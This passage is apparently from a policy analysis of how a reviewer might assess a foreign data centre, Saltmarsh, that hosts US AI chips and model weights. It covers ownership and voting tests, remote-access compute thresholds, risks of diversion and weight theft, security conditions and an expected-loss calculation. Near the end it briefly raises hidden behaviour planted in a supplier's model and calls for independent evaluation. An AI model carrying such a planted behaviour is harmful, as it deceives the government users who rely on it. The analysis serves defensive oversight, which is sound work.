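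The size of the order also needs an explanation. In its questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks why a data centre needs the controlled goods and how much computing each use requires. Suppose the government's model needs 2,000 of the 20,000 accelerators ordered, and customers have signed contracts for another 9,000. The remaining 9,000 have no known user, though Saltmarsh may be planning for growth. The reviewer can license the first 11,000 and consider the rest when Saltmarsh has customers for them.

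### Who could direct it

The sovereign fund owns 55 percent, so even if every public shareholder were secretly a front for a listed Chinese company, their holdings would total 45 percent. The Affiliates Rule would therefore not apply if it came back into force, provided the sovereign fund has no listed owners.

Votes need a separate check from equity, because the export programme's test for local partners covers a majority of either. If each of the investment fund's shares carried ten votes and every other share carried one, then for every 100 shares the fund would have 150 votes and everyone else 85. Saltmarsh would then fail the test even though the fund held only 15 percent of its equity. The articles of association should show how many votes each share carries.

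The telecoms questions cover anyone who holds at least 5 percent. According to *FCC Finalizes Standard Questions for Applicants*, from the law firm Wiley, government staff advised that a foreign stake below 10 percent, or several such stakes together, can sometimes pose a risk. The investment fund holds well over 5 percent, but the questions could still miss a risk among the public shareholders. Seven of them with about 4.3 percent each could own the whole 30 percent without any reaching 5 percent.

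Suppose Saltmarsh provides its share register and articles but withholds its agreement with the investment fund, saying the agreement is confidential. The reviewer knows the fund has one of nine board seats but doesn't know whether it can veto contracts or the choice of chief executive. Under the rule in the table, the reviewer assumes it can and treats the fund as having control until Saltmarsh shows otherwise.

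The reviewer also has to ask separately about the fund's military ties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's criteria for approved data centres, which probably lapsed with the AI Diffusion Rule, ruled out ties to certain military end users. They covered the company's parents, subsidiaries and staff, but the fund, as a 15 percent shareholder, is not a parent.

### Whether the law forbids the arrangement

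Saltmarsh's ultimate parent is in its home country, so the restrictions on companies with a Chinese headquarters don't apply to it. Its customer does have a Chinese headquarters, and the November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence when such customers get more than 12,000,000 TPP.

| Accelerators the customer rents | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at one site | 300 × 36,000 = 10,800,000 | Below the threshold |
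| 333 at one site | 333 × 36,000 = 11,988,000 | Just below |
| 300 at one site and 50 at a linked site | 350 × 36,000 = 12,600,000 | Above |
| 300 at one site and 50 at a separate site | 10,800,000 and 1,800,000 | Each site is below |

The current rental is lawful without a remote-access licence, assuming there are no other customers of this kind. Adding 50 accelerators at a linked site would require a licence, even though neither site exceeds the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster notes that the link can be purely digital.

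The reviewer needs a network diagram and the records that allocate chips to customers. If Saltmarsh can't show that its sites are separate, the reviewer should add their accelerators together. The reviewer should also include accelerators used by other customers with parents in Macau or the D:5 countries, even those that rent through resellers, since the limit may cover all such customers together. A second such customer with 34 accelerators would bring the total to 334, or 12,024,000 TPP. Mistakes could have serious consequences, since the Bureau of Industry and Security is considering Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies involved in evasion.

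The law on the model is less clear. The US control list no longer includes model weights, but the Trump administration has a separate framework for AI models that it had not published by mid-October 2026. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The American developer would be doing this at Saltmarsh, so it should get a written answer from the US government before it sends the weights. Without one, the reviewer can still consider the chips but should leave the model out of the approval.

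### What could go wrong

| Harm | Route at this site | Would anyone notice? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Staff replace servers with dummies and sell the originals | Yes, if inspectors open enough servers | Partly, by stopping later deliveries |
| Barred remote use | The Chinese-owned customer rents more through a front company | Only if someone finds the front's owner | No, the customer keeps any model it has trained |
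| Tampering | An administrator installs altered firmware | Perhaps not | Usually, once someone finds it |
| Theft of weights | A technician or administrator copies the model | Perhaps never | No |
| Disclosure of government data | An administrator reads the logs | Perhaps never | No |
| Loss of service | Saltmarsh, the developer or either government stops the system | At once | Yes, if there is another site |

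Diversion is the easiest of these to test. If 2 percent of the site's servers were dummies, an inspector who opened 150 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The validated end-user questionnaire already requires a signed promise to allow on-site reviews by US officials.

For theft, the reviewer would need access records, camera footage and measurements of outgoing data from equipment that Saltmarsh doesn't control. A log that Saltmarsh's own administrators can edit is weak evidence that they copied nothing. Without independent records, the reviewer has to assume a theft would go undetected.

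### The conditions

Each condition should block a route that the reviewer has found. For Saltmarsh, a reasonable package would be:

- The developer's own staff administer the servers that hold the weights. Those servers stand in a locked cage, and the developer controls the locks, the cameras and the decryption keys.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave the cage.
- The investment fund gives up its board seat, any vetoes and its access to technical information.
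- Customers with parents in Macau or the D:5 countries get at most 300 accelerators between them, including any they rent through resellers.
- US officials can inspect the site at short notice, and chips arrive in stages so that there is something to withhold after a breach.

The reviewer should test these safeguards before relying on them. A test team can try to open the cage, and someone can request a 301st accelerator from the allocation system. The fund's promise to stay passive is harder to test, since its managers can still call the chief executive. If the cage won't be ready for six months, it can't protect a model that arrives next week.

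### The expected-loss sum

Suppose the project is worth $200 million a year to the United States and theft of the weights would cost the country $20 billion. The expected yearly loss is the yearly chance of theft multiplied by that cost. The project breaks even when the expected loss equals the benefit, so the break-even chance of theft is $200 million ÷ $20 billion, or 1 percent a year.

Now suppose that the chance without conditions is 4 percent.

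| | Yearly chance of theft | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 4% | $800 million | −$600 million |
| Conditions that halve the chance | 2% | $400 million | −$200 million |
| Break-even | 1% | $200 million | 0 |
| Conditions that cut it tenfold | 0.4% | $80 million | +$120 million |

The project still fails the assessment if the conditions only halve the chance of theft. They have to cut it by a factor of more than four, or more than five if they cost $40 million a year to run, which lowers the net benefit to $160 million. The calculation also counts only theft and no other harms, so it makes approval look better than it should.

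No reviewer can measure that factor, because thefts are rare and may go undetected, and there are few comparable sites. A site with a 2 percent yearly chance of theft has about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one, and a site with a 0.4 percent yearly chance has about a 96 percent chance. Ten years without a theft would therefore hardly help a reviewer distinguish conditions that fail from conditions that pass. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance was below 1 percent, the reviewer would need about 300 site-years without a theft, such as 30 identical sites for ten years, and would have to be sure of detecting every theft.

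The combined effect of the conditions depends on whether they can fail together. Three safeguards that each halve the chance would cut it from 4 percent to 0.5 percent if they worked independently. If one dishonest supervisor can get around all three, they may do little more than one safeguard would, leaving the chance near 2 percent. A break-in test can find an open route, but it can't measure how often someone will use it. The 4 percent and $20 billion figures are also guesses.

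The calculation is still useful for rejecting bad arguments. An official who wants to approve the project has to explain why it is more than four times safer with the conditions than without them, and which routes the conditions close. Citing "robust safeguards" does neither. The host would do a different calculation, based mainly on the harm from losing the service.

### The decision

The reviewer can avoid some of the guesswork by reducing the possible loss. Suppose the developer installs an older model, whose theft would cost $2 billion, and the yearly benefit falls to $150 million. The break-even chance of theft rises to 7.5 percent. Even if the reviewer assumes that none of the conditions lowers the risk, a 4 percent chance of theft gives an expected loss of $80 million, well below the benefit. The reviewer still needs the 4 percent estimate to be roughly right, but no longer has to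 assume a tenfold reduction that nobody can demonstrate.

A sensible decision would be to approve the first 11,000 accelerators and the older model, once the cage works and the developer has its written answer about the law. The newest model would stay on the developer's servers in the United States, which the host may dislike because any ministry that wants to use it would have to send its queries abroad. If Saltmarsh still refuses to show its agreement with the investment fund, the approval should exclude the older model and cover only chips that inspectors can count and whose customers the reviewer knows.

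The written decision should list the facts it relies on, such as the fund's 15 percent and the customer's 300 accelerators, so that people can later tell whether a change matters.

### What should reopen the review

| Event | Who should report it | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The investment fund buys shares, lends money or regains a board seat | Saltmarsh, within three business days | No new administrator accounts |
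| Customers with parents in Macau or the D:5 countries ask for more than 300 accelerators | Whoever allocates the chips | The extra chips stay unavailable |
| A customer gets a new ultimate parent | The customer, under its contract | The reviewer recounts the TPP |
| Engineers plan to link two sites | Saltmarsh's network manager | The link stays off until the recount |
| The developer wants to install a more valuable model | The developer | The older model stays |
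| Servers stop reporting, or a guard turns an inspector away | The American monitoring team | Deliveries stop |
| A relevant law or blacklist changes | The reviewer | The legal checks start again |

The Pentagon's proposed rule for its contractors sets a deadline of three business days. The limit of 300 accelerators is 33 below the legal threshold, so Saltmarsh has time to apply for a licence before anyone breaks the law.

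Some changes produce no obvious event. An administrator can get into debt, or a customer's small research project can slowly grow large. So the approval should also expire after a year unless the reviewer renews it.

### Changing one fact

#### Saltmarsh only leases out the building

If an American company runs the servers and Saltmarsh supplies only the building, power and cooling, Saltmarsh's administrators are no longer likely thieves. The investment fund also matters less, since it can't use Saltmarsh to read anything on the servers. The reviewer should ask the American company about its staff instead. The 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to that company's customers in the same way.

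The landlord can still stop the work. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that US data centres depend on control systems that outsiders can manipulate, and a site abroad has the same weakness. If a day without service costs $5 million, a ten-day shutdown costs $50 million, and four in a year would cancel the $200 million benefit. A shutdown is a much more tolerable risk than a $20 billion theft, but a landlord with keys to the server rooms could also let a thief in. The reviewer needs a list of everyone who can open the doors or change the cooling. Without that list, the reviewer should assume that Saltmarsh can do both.

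#### The model is open-weight

Anyone can already download the model, so the sum no longer includes the $20 billion loss, and the cage is no longer needed to keep the weights secret. If the remaining harms would cost $1 billion in total, the project breaks even when their yearly probability is 20 percent.

The risks to the ministry's data and to the chips stay the same. For the model, the main evidence is now a fingerprint check by someone outside Saltmarsh. If the fingerprint does not match and there is no record of who fine-tuned the model, the ministry should reinstall the published version.

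#### Saltmarsh supplies the model

The main danger is now hidden behaviour in the model, which Saltmarsh could plant, and Saltmarsh also runs the servers. The reviewer needs the weights, the sources of the training data and tests by an independent evaluator. If Saltmarsh refuses, the government can still use the model for tasks where people check every answer, but not to write software for the power grid.

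The ownership result also changes, because with the sovereign fund holding 55 percent, Saltmarsh would fail the export programme's American-ownership test for model owners. It would have to either qualify as a National Champion Enterprise or publish the weights and work through an American company. For national-champion status, the International Trade Administration expects the proposal to name the firm and explain why including it advances the US national interest. Publishing the weights would not exempt Saltmarsh from the rule against control by a country of concern, so whether it qualifies could depend on the missing agreement with the 15 percent fund.
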